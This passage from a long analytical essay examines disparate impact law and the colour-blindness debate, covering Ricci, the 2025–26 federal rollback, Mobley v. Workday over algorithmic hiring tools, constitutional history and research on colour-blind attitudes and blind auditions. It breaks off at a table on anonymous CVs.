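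The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four in 2009. Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the successful candidates, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful excuse. He declined to require proof that an employer was violating the disparate impact provisions before it could act, because hardly any employers would then comply voluntarily. He also rejected a good-faith fear of liability as a sufficient excuse, since it would let employers throw out results at the slightest sign of a gap and keep going until they had the racial balance they wanted. He adopted an intermediate standard from the constitutional cases, under which the employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did nothing.

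New Haven had a strong basis for only the first of the three steps. The gap was plain, but the consultant's work suggested that the exams were job-related, and the city lacked strong evidence that it had refused to adopt an equally valid alternative. Possible alternatives included giving the oral exam more weight or using simulated emergencies. Kennedy added that if Black firefighters now sued, the city could defend itself by citing this judgment. In 2011 a federal appeals court nevertheless let such a suit proceed. It was brought by Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who had come top in the oral exam for lieutenant and objected to the city's 60% weighting of the written part.

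Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting for four justices, did not think an employer discriminates when it discards a test for everyone because it doubts the test is fair. She would have asked only whether the city had good cause to believe it could not defend the exams. In her view, the majority had put the two halves of Title VII in conflict, although Congress meant both to serve equal opportunity.

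Timing mattered to Kennedy because candidates had studied for months under known rules, and the city changed course after it saw who had won. He wrote that before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity. Under this passage, an employer that compares versions of a screening model before scoring any applicants has a better argument than one that discards the scores afterwards.

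The majority decided the case under the statute alone. In a concurrence, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this merely postponed the larger question of how the government can require employers to discriminate by race if it may not do so itself. He predicted that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. He considered whether the two could be reconciled by treating disparate impact only as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination. But he suspected that the statute was too broad to be read this way, because it has no defence for an employer that acted in good faith.

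### The federal retreat

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. A president can choose which cases the government brings, but how much of the liability disappears depends on its legal source.

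| Statute | Basis of effects liability | Position if federal agencies withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII (employment) | The statute's own text since 1991 | Workers can still sue under the three-step test |
| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's interpretation in 2015 | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Mainly a regulation and legislative history | Courts would have to decide whether the statute covers it |
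| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Agency regulations | Little remains, because private people cannot enforce those regulations |

The retreat has gone furthest under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government can enforce the effects regulations under that statute. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own effects regulations, saying that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination. No Title VI rule now prohibits unintentional racial effects in programmes that the department funds.

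In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove the effects test from its credit regulation, and in January 2026 the housing department did the same for its fair housing rules. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, then issued opinions on Title VII on 9 June 2026 and on credit on 12 June.

### The argument of the Title VII opinion

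Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's provisions on unequal effects were constitutional as the agency applied them. The office concluded that they were not. Its opinion starts from the rule in *Washington v. Davis* that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, and that an employer that fears being sued can most easily protect itself by watching its racial results and adjusting them. It regards that adjustment as intentional discrimination against whoever loses by it, even if the new rule never mentions race. It concludes that the government, which may not discriminate, also may not pressure employers into discriminating.

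The lawyers then turn to *Callais* and read Title VII as the Supreme Court had read the Voting Rights Act there, which spares them from calling Title VII itself unconstitutional. On this reading, disparate impact serves only to uncover practices that probably conceal an intent to discriminate. They propose three limits, and consider all of them essential:

- An employer can show business necessity by showing that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Courts should presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related.
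- The plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices. This applies to the complaint as well as to the trial.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would have a smaller unequal effect and work equally well, taking its cost and other burdens into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

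The lawyers also reject two sets of EEOC rules. One, the validation scheme in the Uniform Guidelines, lists 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study comparing test scores with job performance. The other encouraged employers to adopt affirmative action plans when they found an actual or potential disparate impact.

Their point about incentives has some force. In the four-fifths example, the employer can see that the problem would go away if ten more Black candidates passed, and *Ricci* shows that employers react to such numbers. But an employer can also respond by validating the test or switching to a better one for everybody. *Ricci* also makes it unlawful to discard results over a racial gap without strong evidence of liability. The lawyers reply that employers will feel pressure to act on race even when they would have won a disparate impact case.

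The comparison with *Callais* is weaker. Justice Alito relied on the limits of Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans only intentional discrimination. Title VII's application to private employers rests on Congress's power to regulate commerce, which has no such limit, and the lawyers do not address the difference. Their reading of *Griggs* is also strained. Burger compared Duke Power's requirements to Aesop's fable in which the fox and the stork each serve food in a dish the other cannot use. The lawyers take the fable as evidence that *Griggs* was about likely intent, since the host in the story knows what he is doing. But the Court accepted that the company had not intended to discriminate and still ruled against it. The company's two requirements, a diploma and general aptitude tests, are both among the practices the lawyers would presume lawful.

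The limit on alternatives has stronger legal support. The lawyers cite *Wards Cove* for the idea that cost matters, but four justices had already said so in 1988, before the cut-off date Congress chose in 1991.

### Replies, and what the opinion cannot do

The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defend disparate impact as long-standing and constitutional in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute by order, rule or memorandum. They agree that effects claims can expose disguised intent, but they also want the law to reach unconscious prejudice and unintended barriers that have no good justification, which the Justice Department's reading would mostly not cover.

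In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC announced a joint explainer in which civil rights groups set out what they believe the lawyers got wrong. The groups maintain that employers must still deal with practices that cause unjustified disparate impacts.

The critics are right about the opinion's legal effect. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), advises employers that the opinion does not bind the courts. It does not change Title VII, workers' right to sue under it or state anti-discrimination laws. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title VII's effects provisions are constitutional. An employer that relies on the opinion could therefore still lose in court.

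The opinion carries weight inside the government, and the EEOC has been rescinding the rules that the opinion criticised. Sullivan & Cromwell reported in early July 2026 that the agency had rescinded its affirmative action guidance. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted in October to rescind 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The Justice Department's lawyers had singled out similar EEOC advice on background checks. The agency has also proposed to stop collecting yearly workforce reports by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

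The EEOC may rescind the Uniform Guidelines next. Its proposal to do so went to the White House for review in the autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would remove the EEOC's official endorsement of the four-fifths rule but would not change the three-step test. Judges could still consider the ratio as evidence, since the guidelines never bound them.

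### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private suits matter more now that the federal government is withdrawing, and the most closely watched one over automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a software company, without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

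Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, so he first had to show that Title VII covers a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July, she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The statute's definition of an employer includes agents, and the customers had allegedly delegated rejecting some applicants and recommending others to Workday's software. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who has no part in the choice when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40.

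Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She found it plausible that the software could infer Mobley's race from details such as his college. But he had alleged no facts to suggest that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and being aware of an unequal effect is not enough. The disparate impact claims survived because Mobley had plausibly alleged everything he needed for the first step:

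- The practice was the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. The tools varied between employers, but Lin thought the pattern of rejections made a common discriminatory component plausible.
- The disparity was Mobley's complete lack of success. Lin compared it to more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics all being turned away by one employer.
- Causation was plausible because of the number of rejections, the hours at which some arrived, and the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data.

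The comparison with 100 applicants was generous, because one man's applications share much besides his race, including the rest of his CV. They cannot show how often the software passes Black and white applicants. Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the plaintiffs will need those pass rates to win.

Workday calls the claims false. A spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That is a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but it does not answer the claim Mobley is still pursuing, which does not depend on the software having information about anyone's race. The company's statement that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups is more relevant to that claim.

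The age claim has moved faster than the race claim. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed it to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Two months later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she included people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. On 6 March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, a ruling Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel left age out of its argument because courts do not treat it as a suspect classification like race.

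On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to sue under California's anti-discrimination law even if they lived and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the company can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct. The state claims, which include race, could therefore survive even if courts read Title VII more narrowly. Lin also dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, but the Title VII claim on behalf of Black applicants remains.

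The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

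This argument concerns the first step of the test, where a plaintiff has to identify a particular practice. In 2024 Lin required only a plausible allegation that the tools had something in common, but now the plaintiffs need evidence. If she accepts Workday's account, applicants may have to prove the effect of each tool as each employer set it up. Mobley's more than 100 rejections would then be divided among many employers, with far too few at any one of them to show a disparity.

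## The legal case for and against colour-blindness

If courts extend the colour-blind rule to statutes such as Title VII, employers will have little legal reason to narrow unintended racial gaps. Whether courts should do so depends on how strong the case for the rule is. Its supporters appeal to the history of the Fourteenth Amendment and to the danger of letting officials sort people by race. Its critics dispute this account of the history and argue that ignoring race means ignoring how racial inequality came about.

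### What the framers meant

Thomas (2023), in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, made the historical argument at length when he agreed with the ruling on university admissions. In outline, it runs:

1. Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment largely to put the Civil Rights Act of 1866 beyond the reach of later majorities.
2. That Act gave citizens "of every race and color" the same basic rights as white citizens.
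3. The politicians behind both measures wanted the law to draw no racial distinctions.
4. The amendment therefore forbids governments to draw them, even in order to help.

Thomas has good evidence for the third step. Senator Lyman Trumbull first drafted the Act's citizenship clause to cover people "of African descent", then widened it the next day to everyone born in the country. John Lynch, a Black congressman, said in 1875 that a lawmaker's duty was "to know no race, no color". But that was seven years after ratification, and several of Thomas's other clearest quotations also date from the 1870s. Thomas acknowledges that the record of the states' debates is sparse.

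In the same years, Congress also passed laws to help Black people. Dissenting in the same case, Sotomayor cited some of them as evidence that the Equal Protection Clause permits race-conscious measures. In 1865 Congress set up the Freedmen's Bureau, which gave former slaves food, clothing and land. An 1866 law set special rules for paying the agents who helped "colored" soldiers claim their pensions. In 1867 Congress voted money for "freedmen or destitute colored people" in Washington.

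Thomas replies that "freedman" described a legal status rather than a race, and that the Bureau also served white refugees. He thinks the soldiers' law might survive strict scrutiny because agents were overcharging Black soldiers. He suggests that the 1867 grant may have been meant for the shantytowns where many former slaves lived. The first reply is sound but limited. The other two are weaker, since both laws explicitly mentioned colour and his account of the 1867 grant is partly guesswork. As a fallback, he argues that a government may remedy a racial injury it has itself inflicted. Given that concession, the two sides agree that the framers accepted some race-based help, but disagree about how closely the help must be tied to a specific official wrong.

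A third reading lies between theirs. Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the amendment in the Senate, said it would abolish "all class legislation", a nineteenth-century term for laws that burden or favour one group without a good public reason. A law barring Black witnesses from court was class legislation under any interpretation, but aid to people just out of slavery arguably was not, because the whole country had a reason to provide it. This reading supports a strong presumption against racial distinctions, but not a complete ban on them.

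The drafting history is also a problem for Thomas's argument. Representative Thaddeus Stevens proposed a version that expressly prohibited discrimination in civil rights "because of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". The committee replaced it with the present wording, which does not mention race. Thomas believes the substance stayed the same. Andrew Kull concluded in *The Color-Blind Constitution* (1992) that Congress had considered an explicit colour-blind rule and rejected it, even though he favours such a rule. He defends it as a principle that civil rights activists demanded for more than a century, until many of them gave it up in the late 1960s.

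### Why have a flat rule?

The best argument for colour-blindness may rest on the risk of error rather than on what the framers intended. Governments that sorted people by race have usually claimed to be doing good. Officials and judges have a poor record of telling which of these claims were true, and their mistakes have done terrible harm. A flat ban is therefore safer than a case-by-case inquiry, even if it rules out some measures that would have helped.

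Thomas gives three examples. Lawyers for segregated universities told the Supreme Court that separation preserved harmony and gave both races an equal education. Slaveholders called slavery a "positive good". In the 1920s, Harvard developed its policy of judging the whole applicant as a way to keep out Jews, whose share of the first-year class fell from 28% in 1925 to 12% in 1933.

Critics of colour-blindness reply that judges already inquire into racial purposes, as *Washington v. Davis* requires, and that telling a segregation law from a scholarship for Black students is no harder than that. Defenders of colour-blindness can answer that judges look to the past to determine what legislators wanted, but must make a prediction to decide whether a preference will do more good than harm. The disagreement is therefore partly about how officials will behave. People who expect them to abuse racial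 categories want a flat rule, while people who expect them to neglect racial inequality want to leave some discretion.

In *A Colorblind Constitution Is Not Just a Partisan Pet Project*, Somin (2026) defends the colour-blind rule as a protection for individuals against government, whatever their politics. Somin cites *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), in which a white seller sued to enforce a sale to a Black buyer and the Supreme Court struck down Louisville's residential segregation law. Somin argues that the same principle counts against racial profiling by police and immigration agencies.

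That is a fair test of whether supporters of colour-blindness are sincere. West-Faulcon (2025), in *Not Colorblind*, thinks many are not, and objects to calling a campaign "colourblind" when it attacks only the kinds of race-consciousness meant to include people. A Supreme Court decision from September 2025 gives her view some support. It let immigration agents in Los Angeles resume stops based partly on apparent ethnicity, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity could be a relevant factor alongside others. The case concerned the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures rather than equal protection, but anyone who holds Somin's principle should be uncomfortable with the result. It is more a reason to doubt the Court's consistency than a reason to reject the principle.

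### Gotanda's critique

In *A Critique of "Our Constitution Is Color-Blind"* (1991), Gotanda argues that colour-blindness is incoherent as well as harmful. A decision-maker must notice an applicant's race before choosing to disregard it. Gotanda therefore describes what judges call colour-blindness as nonrecognition, in which the decision-maker has information about race but sets it aside.

He is right about most face-to-face decisions, but this doesn't make the rule contradictory. Judges are legally expected to disregard inadmissible evidence they have heard, and an examiner who marks anonymous scripts never learns the candidates' race. The more serious difficulty is checking that an official disregarded race, because doing so requires comparing the results by race.

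Gotanda's second charge is that the doctrine strips race of its history. He finds four meanings of "race" in the Supreme Court's opinions:

- Status-race is a mark of inferior standing, as in the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which held that Black people could not be citizens.
- Formal-race is a neutral label, such as skin colour, with no connection to wealth, education or anything else about a person.
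- Historical-race refers to past and continuing subordination.
- Culture-race covers shared customs, beliefs and institutions, such as Black churches and colleges.

Gotanda argues that the modern justices mostly mean formal-race, as the majority did in *Plessy* when it claimed that segregation implied inferiority only if Black people chose to see it that way. The choice of meaning decides cases such as the challenge to Richmond's 30% set-aside for minority contractors. If race means historical-race, the set-aside was a response to those contractors' exclusion from the building trades, and white contractors had no comparable history. If race means formal-race, the two groups are interchangeable and the city needs the same extraordinary justification for favouring either. Gotanda calls it perverse that the justices once used this test against segregation and now use it to strike down attempts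 to repair segregation's effects.

In the Richmond case, Justice Scalia argued that the effects of past discrimination came from a tendency to judge people by race, and that a measure which strengthens this tendency cannot remedy them. Gotanda replies that the problem was never classification in the abstract, because white people judged Black people and not the other way round. He is right about who did the harm in the past, but whether official racial distinctions encourage prejudice today is a separate question for psychologists.

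Gotanda proposes replacing colour-blindness with an approach modelled on the law of religion. American governments may not establish a church, but they can acknowledge religion and make room for its practice. He suggests they could likewise recognise and support racial cultures while being forbidden to establish racial domination. The analogy is attractive, but an opponent of affirmative action could also use it, because a government may not prefer one church to another.

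The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva goes further in *Racism without Racists* (2003) and treats colour-blindness as an ideology. From surveys and interviews, he argues that many white Americans use the language of equal opportunity and individual choice to explain racial inequality away and to oppose measures against it. If he is right, self-serving reasons explain part of the principle's popularity, but they don't show that the principle is unsound. The civil rights activists Kull describes supported it because they opposed racial inequality.

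### Equal rules and unequal starting points

Justice Harlan did not expect a colour-blind law to produce equality. In *Critique of Harlan's Colorblind Constitution from Roberts's Revisions*, Onwuachi-Willig (2023) examines how Roberts used Harlan's *Plessy* dissent in the admissions case. In the passage Roberts highlighted, Harlan denied that the country has any "superior, dominant, ruling class of citizens". Just before it, Harlan wrote that the white race was dominant in prestige, education, wealth and power, and would remain so "for all time" if it kept to its principles.

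Critics of colour-blindness use his expectation as an objection to it. Past laws and policies gave white families better access to property and schooling, and those advantages now help people do well under rules that never mention race. They argue that a neutral rule will therefore pass the old inequality on, and that a government that insists on such rules is helping to preserve it.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent, which *The Nation* reprinted as *A Tragedy for Us All*, begins from the claim that "Our country has never been colorblind." She imagines two applicants to the University of North Carolina: John, who is white and would be the seventh generation of his family to attend, and James, who is Black and would be the first. The university admitted no Black undergraduates until a court ordered it to in 1955, so James's family could not have attended for most of those seven generations.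 In her view, an admissions officer who has to ignore race cannot compare the two applicants properly.

Ralph Richard Banks and Victor Wu call the link between race and people's circumstances "racial entanglement", and Banks and colleagues find it hard to name any part of American life without it. The law professor Reva Siegel argued in the 1990s that legal change can leave such patterns largely intact. When a hierarchy comes under attack, she wrote, lawmakers and judges tend to replace its rules and reasons with new ones that preserve much of it.

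Thomas replies to Jackson that the university can give James credit for being the first in his family to attend, without asking his race. He adds that averages are a poor guide to individuals, and that a racial preference might give James's place to Jack, the Black son of a multimillionaire. Finally, he argues that if statistical gaps alone justify racial measures, the measures must continue until every gap has gone, whatever caused it. Other justices have similarly argued that judges cannot determine how large a remedy should be or when it should end, because nobody can calculate how much of a present gap comes from a state's own past wrongs, how much from private prejudice and how much from neither.

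Coleman Hughes accepts much of this in *The End of Race Politics* (2024), which defends colour-blindness in both private life and public policy. He would direct help by class, which would include James and exclude Jack. This approach works only as well as officials can measure disadvantage. Black families typically have less wealth than white families with the same income, and few application forms record whether a lender turned away an applicant's grandparents. A class-based rule will miss some disadvantage if race carries information about it that the form leaves out. Otherwise, Thomas is right that race adds only a stereotype.

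The difficulty of measurement is a much weaker objection to disparate impact than to preferences. A plaintiff under Title VII only has to trace a gap to an employer's practice, so nobody has to work out how much of it slavery or segregation caused. The premise that neutral rules transmit inequality also supports the view that an employer should drop a rule that has unequal effects and serves no good purpose, which is a milder conclusion than Jackson's.

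### The racial categories

Officials who distribute benefits by race need categories that match the people they mean to help. Defenders of colour-blindness argue that the official categories do not, and that using them teaches everyone that the labels matter. Roberts made this objection to "Asian" in the Supreme Court's majority opinion, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with him, traced the usual racial categories to federal officials in the 1970s. The categories come largely from a 1977 directive on government statistics, as the law professor David Bernstein recounts in *Classified* (2022). The directive's drafters warned that the categories were not scientific and should not determine eligibility for federal programmes.

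Thomas asks which box an applicant from the Middle East or the Philippines should tick. He also argues that preferences stigmatise the whole favoured group, because nobody can tell which members would have been admitted without them.

Gotanda agrees that the categories are arbitrary. Under American practice, anyone with a known Black ancestor has counted as Black, a rule anthropologists call hypodescent, while in Brazil a person's classification could change with wealth. He recounts how Susie Phipps, a Louisiana woman who had always believed she was white, discovered that her birth certificate recorded her parents as "colored". She sued to change it and lost. Thomas sees such cases as a reason to stop using the categories, while Gotanda concludes from them that governments helped to create the groups and that people have lived with the consequences.

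Critics add that discriminators use the same crude groups. A landlord who turns away Black tenants does not ask whether their grandparents came from Alabama or Nigeria, so anyone who wants to detect his discrimination has to group tenants the same way. The plaintiffs in the admissions case used statistics on Asian American applicants to argue that Harvard had disadvantaged them, even though Roberts found that category too broad.

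So the objection is stronger against some uses of the categories than others. A broad racial group may be the right unit for finding discrimination but a bad one for awarding compensation, which is supposed to go to those who were harmed.

### Who bears the cost

Thomas points out that today's 17-year-olds did not create segregation, and that some of those who lose places to racial preferences belong to groups with their own history of mistreatment. Congress banned Chinese immigration in 1882. In 1927 the Supreme Court let Mississippi keep a nine-year-old Chinese American girl out of a white school. The government interned more than 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He concludes that racial preferences make innocent people bear the burden of wrongs that others committed.

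Thomas believes affirmative action also harms the students it is meant to help, because some end up at universities where they are less well prepared than their classmates. Sotomayor called this "mismatch" theory long debunked. Thomas responded by citing a 2016 review by a critic and a defender of affirmative action, who found the evidence "fairly convincing", although the passage he quoted concerned law schools.

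The obvious reply is that neutral rules have innocent losers too. James did nothing to keep his family out of the university. Barnes (2015), in *The More Things Change*, revisits legal scholar Alan Freeman's older criticism that courts look at what perpetrators did and not at the conditions their victims live in. If a judge looks only for a perpetrator, a white applicant who loses to a preference has a complaint because an official acted on that applicant's race, while James has none. Both applicants have lost something through no fault of their own if the judge looks at conditions instead.

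Defenders of colour-blindness also say that a racial classification fails to treat people as individuals. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means taking proper account of the choices by which people define themselves. On this account, an official who assumes that a Black applicant must hold certain opinions disrespects the applicant's individuality, but using race is not disrespectful in itself. A white or Asian applicant who loses a place may still have been treated unfairly, but for some other reason.

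The remaining disagreement is a moral one about responsibility. Thomas holds a government to a stricter standard for losses it causes by deciding on the basis of race than for inequalities it leaves in place. His critics see little difference when the government helped create those inequalities. How much this matters also depends on the measure. A quota takes identifiable places out of competition. An employer that replaces one screening model with another before scoring anyone improves the prospects of some white and Black applicants and worsens those of others in both groups, and it may never know who would have got an interview under the old model.

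## What happens when people ignore race or cannot see it

Justice Scalia argued in the Richmond case that official racial distinctions strengthen the habit of judging people by race. Critics of colour-blindness believe that people who refuse to notice race will overlook discrimination. Researchers have tested versions of both claims about behaviour, but they often use one name for two different situations. In some studies, people can see someone's race but disregard it, because of a message they have read or because mentioning race seems rude. In others, a screen or an edited document hides the person's race from them.

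### Disregarding race

White Americans may avoid mentioning race even when it would be useful, as Norton, Sommers and colleagues found in *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (2006). In one experiment, white participants were good at sorting faces by race but understated their ability. In another, they had to describe people in a matching game, so race was an obvious clue. They mentioned race less often with a Black partner than with a white one, and did worse at the game as a result.

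*Seeing Race and Seeming Racist?*, by Norton, Sommers and Apfelbaum, describes four follow-up experiments which suggest that people avoid mentioning race strategically. White participants adjusted to what seemed socially expected, and those most concerned about appearing biased were the most likely to avoid mentioning it. Children seem to learn the habit at about ten. In *Learning (Not) to Talk About Race*, by Apfelbaum, Sommers and colleagues, children of 8 and 9 did better than children of 10 and 11 at a sorting task in which mentioning race helped, although the older children did better at a version that didn't involve race.

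All of these games reward players for mentioning race. An employer choosing an accountant has no such reason to mention it, so the games are better evidence of how people handle awkward conversations than of how they hire.

*In Blind Pursuit of Racial Equality?* (2010) comes closer to the legal dispute because it tested whether children noticed discrimination. Apfelbaum, Pauker, Sommers and Ambady gave about 60 pupils aged 8 to 11 either a colour-blind message about racial equality, which played down racial differences, or one that encouraged them to value those differences. The children then heard about several incidents, including one in which a Black child was tripped during a football game because of his race. Half of the colour-blind group called this discrimination, compared with nearly 80% of the other group, according to Davis Vanguard's *Equal Protection, Not Colorblindness*. The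 colour-blind group also described the incidents in ways that made teachers less likely to step in.

With about 30 children in each group, a 30-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The experiment also compared the two messages only with each other, so it cannot show whether the colour-blind message made children less alert or the other message made them more alert.

In Richeson and Nussbaum's *The Impact of Multiculturalism Versus Color-Blindness on Racial Bias* (2004), about 50 white American students read a text in favour of either colour-blindness or multiculturalism. Those who read the colour-blind text showed more bias in favour of white people than those who read the multicultural one, both on a questionnaire and on a timed sorting test of automatic associations. The sample was small and included only white American students, which limits how far the result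 can be generalised.

### Four beliefs, four outcomes

*On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls* (Leslie, Bono and colleagues, 2020) combined 296 results and separated three beliefs that researchers often lump together. Colour-blindness here means ignoring group differences. Meritocracy means treating groups equitably and preventing discrimination. Assimilation means expecting minorities to adopt the majority's practices. The paper compared all three with multiculturalism, the belief that people should acknowledge and value differences.

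The table gives the average correlation between each belief and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative number in the first three columns means that people who hold the belief more strongly show less of the problem. An asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

| Belief | Prejudice | Discrimination | Stereotyping | Support for diversity policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
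| Colour-blindness | −0.07 | −0.08* | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Meritocracy | −0.15* | −0.48 | 0.00* | −0.45 |
| Assimilation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.38 |
| Multiculturalism | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.57 |

Colour-blindness is associated with slightly less stereotyping and almost no difference in prejudice. A correlation of −0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation between people. In *The Relationships of Intergroup Ideologies to Ethnic Prejudice*, Whitley and Webster (2018) found a similar result among members of majority groups. Openly expressed prejudice had a very small negative link with colour-blindness, a larger negative link with multiculturalism and a strong positive link with assimilation.

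Part of colour-blindness's poor reputation may therefore come from how researchers measure it. One widely used questionnaire, the Color-Blind Racial Attitudes Scale, asks people whether talking about race causes needless tension, whether everyone who works hard has an equal chance of becoming rich, and whether immigrants should fit in with American values. Leslie and colleagues class only the first as colour-blindness. Someone could think that the law should ignore race and still know that people who work hard have a better chance of becoming rich in some groups than in others.

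The last column also needs careful interpretation, because Leslie and colleagues treat support for policies such as affirmative action as a sign of good relations between groups. Many people who believe in colour-blindness oppose affirmative action on principle, so the negative correlation partly reflects that belief and can't show whether they are right.

These numbers give little support to Scalia's fear, since people who value group differences tend to be less prejudiced. The findings on stereotyping support him a little more. Colour-blindness is associated with less stereotyping of every kind, including neutral generalisations about what groups are like, while multiculturalism is associated only with fewer negative stereotypes. These correlations don't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes, because people who already like other groups may find multiculturalism appealing. Scalia was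 also writing about racial preferences in public contracts, which may affect people differently from a belief or a message about diversity.

The meta-analysis by Leslie and colleagues became part of a public argument in 2023, after Coleman Hughes defended colour-blindness in a TED talk. In an email quoted in Singal's *Is There "An Extensive Body Of Rigorous Research"*, the psychologist Adam Grant told the head of TED that rigorous research directly contradicted Hughes. Grant cited the meta-analysis and said it covered 296 studies, but 296 is the number of results. The findings support the claim that multiculturalism is more consistently linked to good relations between groups than colour-blindness is, which doesn't directly contradict Hughes. He wants people and governments to treat individuals without regard to race. That position is at least as close to what Leslie and colleagues call meritocracy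 as to colour-blindness, and meritocracy has the strongest link of all to low discrimination.

### Blind auditions and anonymous CVs

Hiding race from a decision-maker helps minority candidates when the decision-maker would otherwise have used race against them and cannot guess it from the remaining information. If the decision-maker would not have used race against them, hiding it changes nothing or removes an advantage. A biased decision-maker who can still guess candidates' race continues to discriminate based on those guesses.

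The best-known evidence concerns sex rather than race. Many American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. For *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Goldin and Rouse collected the records of 588 audition rounds at eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 people from the late 1950s to 1995. Some musicians had auditioned both with and without a screen, so Goldin and Rouse could compare the same person's results under both conditions.

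In the 1997 version of the paper, they reported that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning the final round severalfold. They also estimated that blind auditions explained 25% to 46% of the rise in women's share of orchestra places since 1970. According to the more cautious published abstract, some estimates have large standard errors and one effect consistently runs the other way. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About Orchestras and Blind Auditions* (2017) points out that this effect was in the semi-finals, where screens seemed to hurt women.

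The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen argued in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that the study of blind orchestra auditions contains no statistically significant evidence for its famous conclusion. He adds, in a passage quoted by Hot Air (2019), that the unadjusted figures slightly favour men in blind auditions, but that this difference disappears with controls. The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the study's 50% figure came from. Goldin replied that it came from looking only at people who had auditioned both blind and non-blind, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019).

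Goldin and Rouse compared how the same musicians did in orchestra auditions with and without screens. This method makes sense because screens may have encouraged less experienced women to try, which would lower women's average results in blind rounds. But few musicians played in both kinds of audition, so the estimates are imprecise. The study is moderate evidence that screens helped women in some rounds, but poor evidence of how much.

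Where decision-makers already favour a group, hiding identity can disadvantage that group. In *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017), the Australian government's behavioural economics team asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist candidates from invented CVs. A woman's name on a CV raised its chance of selection by about 3% and a man's name lowered it by about the same amount, so removing the names would have reduced the number of women shortlisted.

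*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a similarly surprising result from a French trial with real vacancies. The public employment service invited about 1,000 firms to take part, and roughly three in five agreed. The service then randomly sent each participating firm either ordinary CVs or CVs without the name, address and other personal details. The study counted candidates as minority if they had an immigrant background or an address in a deprived neighbourhood.

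| | Minority candidates' chance of an interview | Other candidates' chance of an interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
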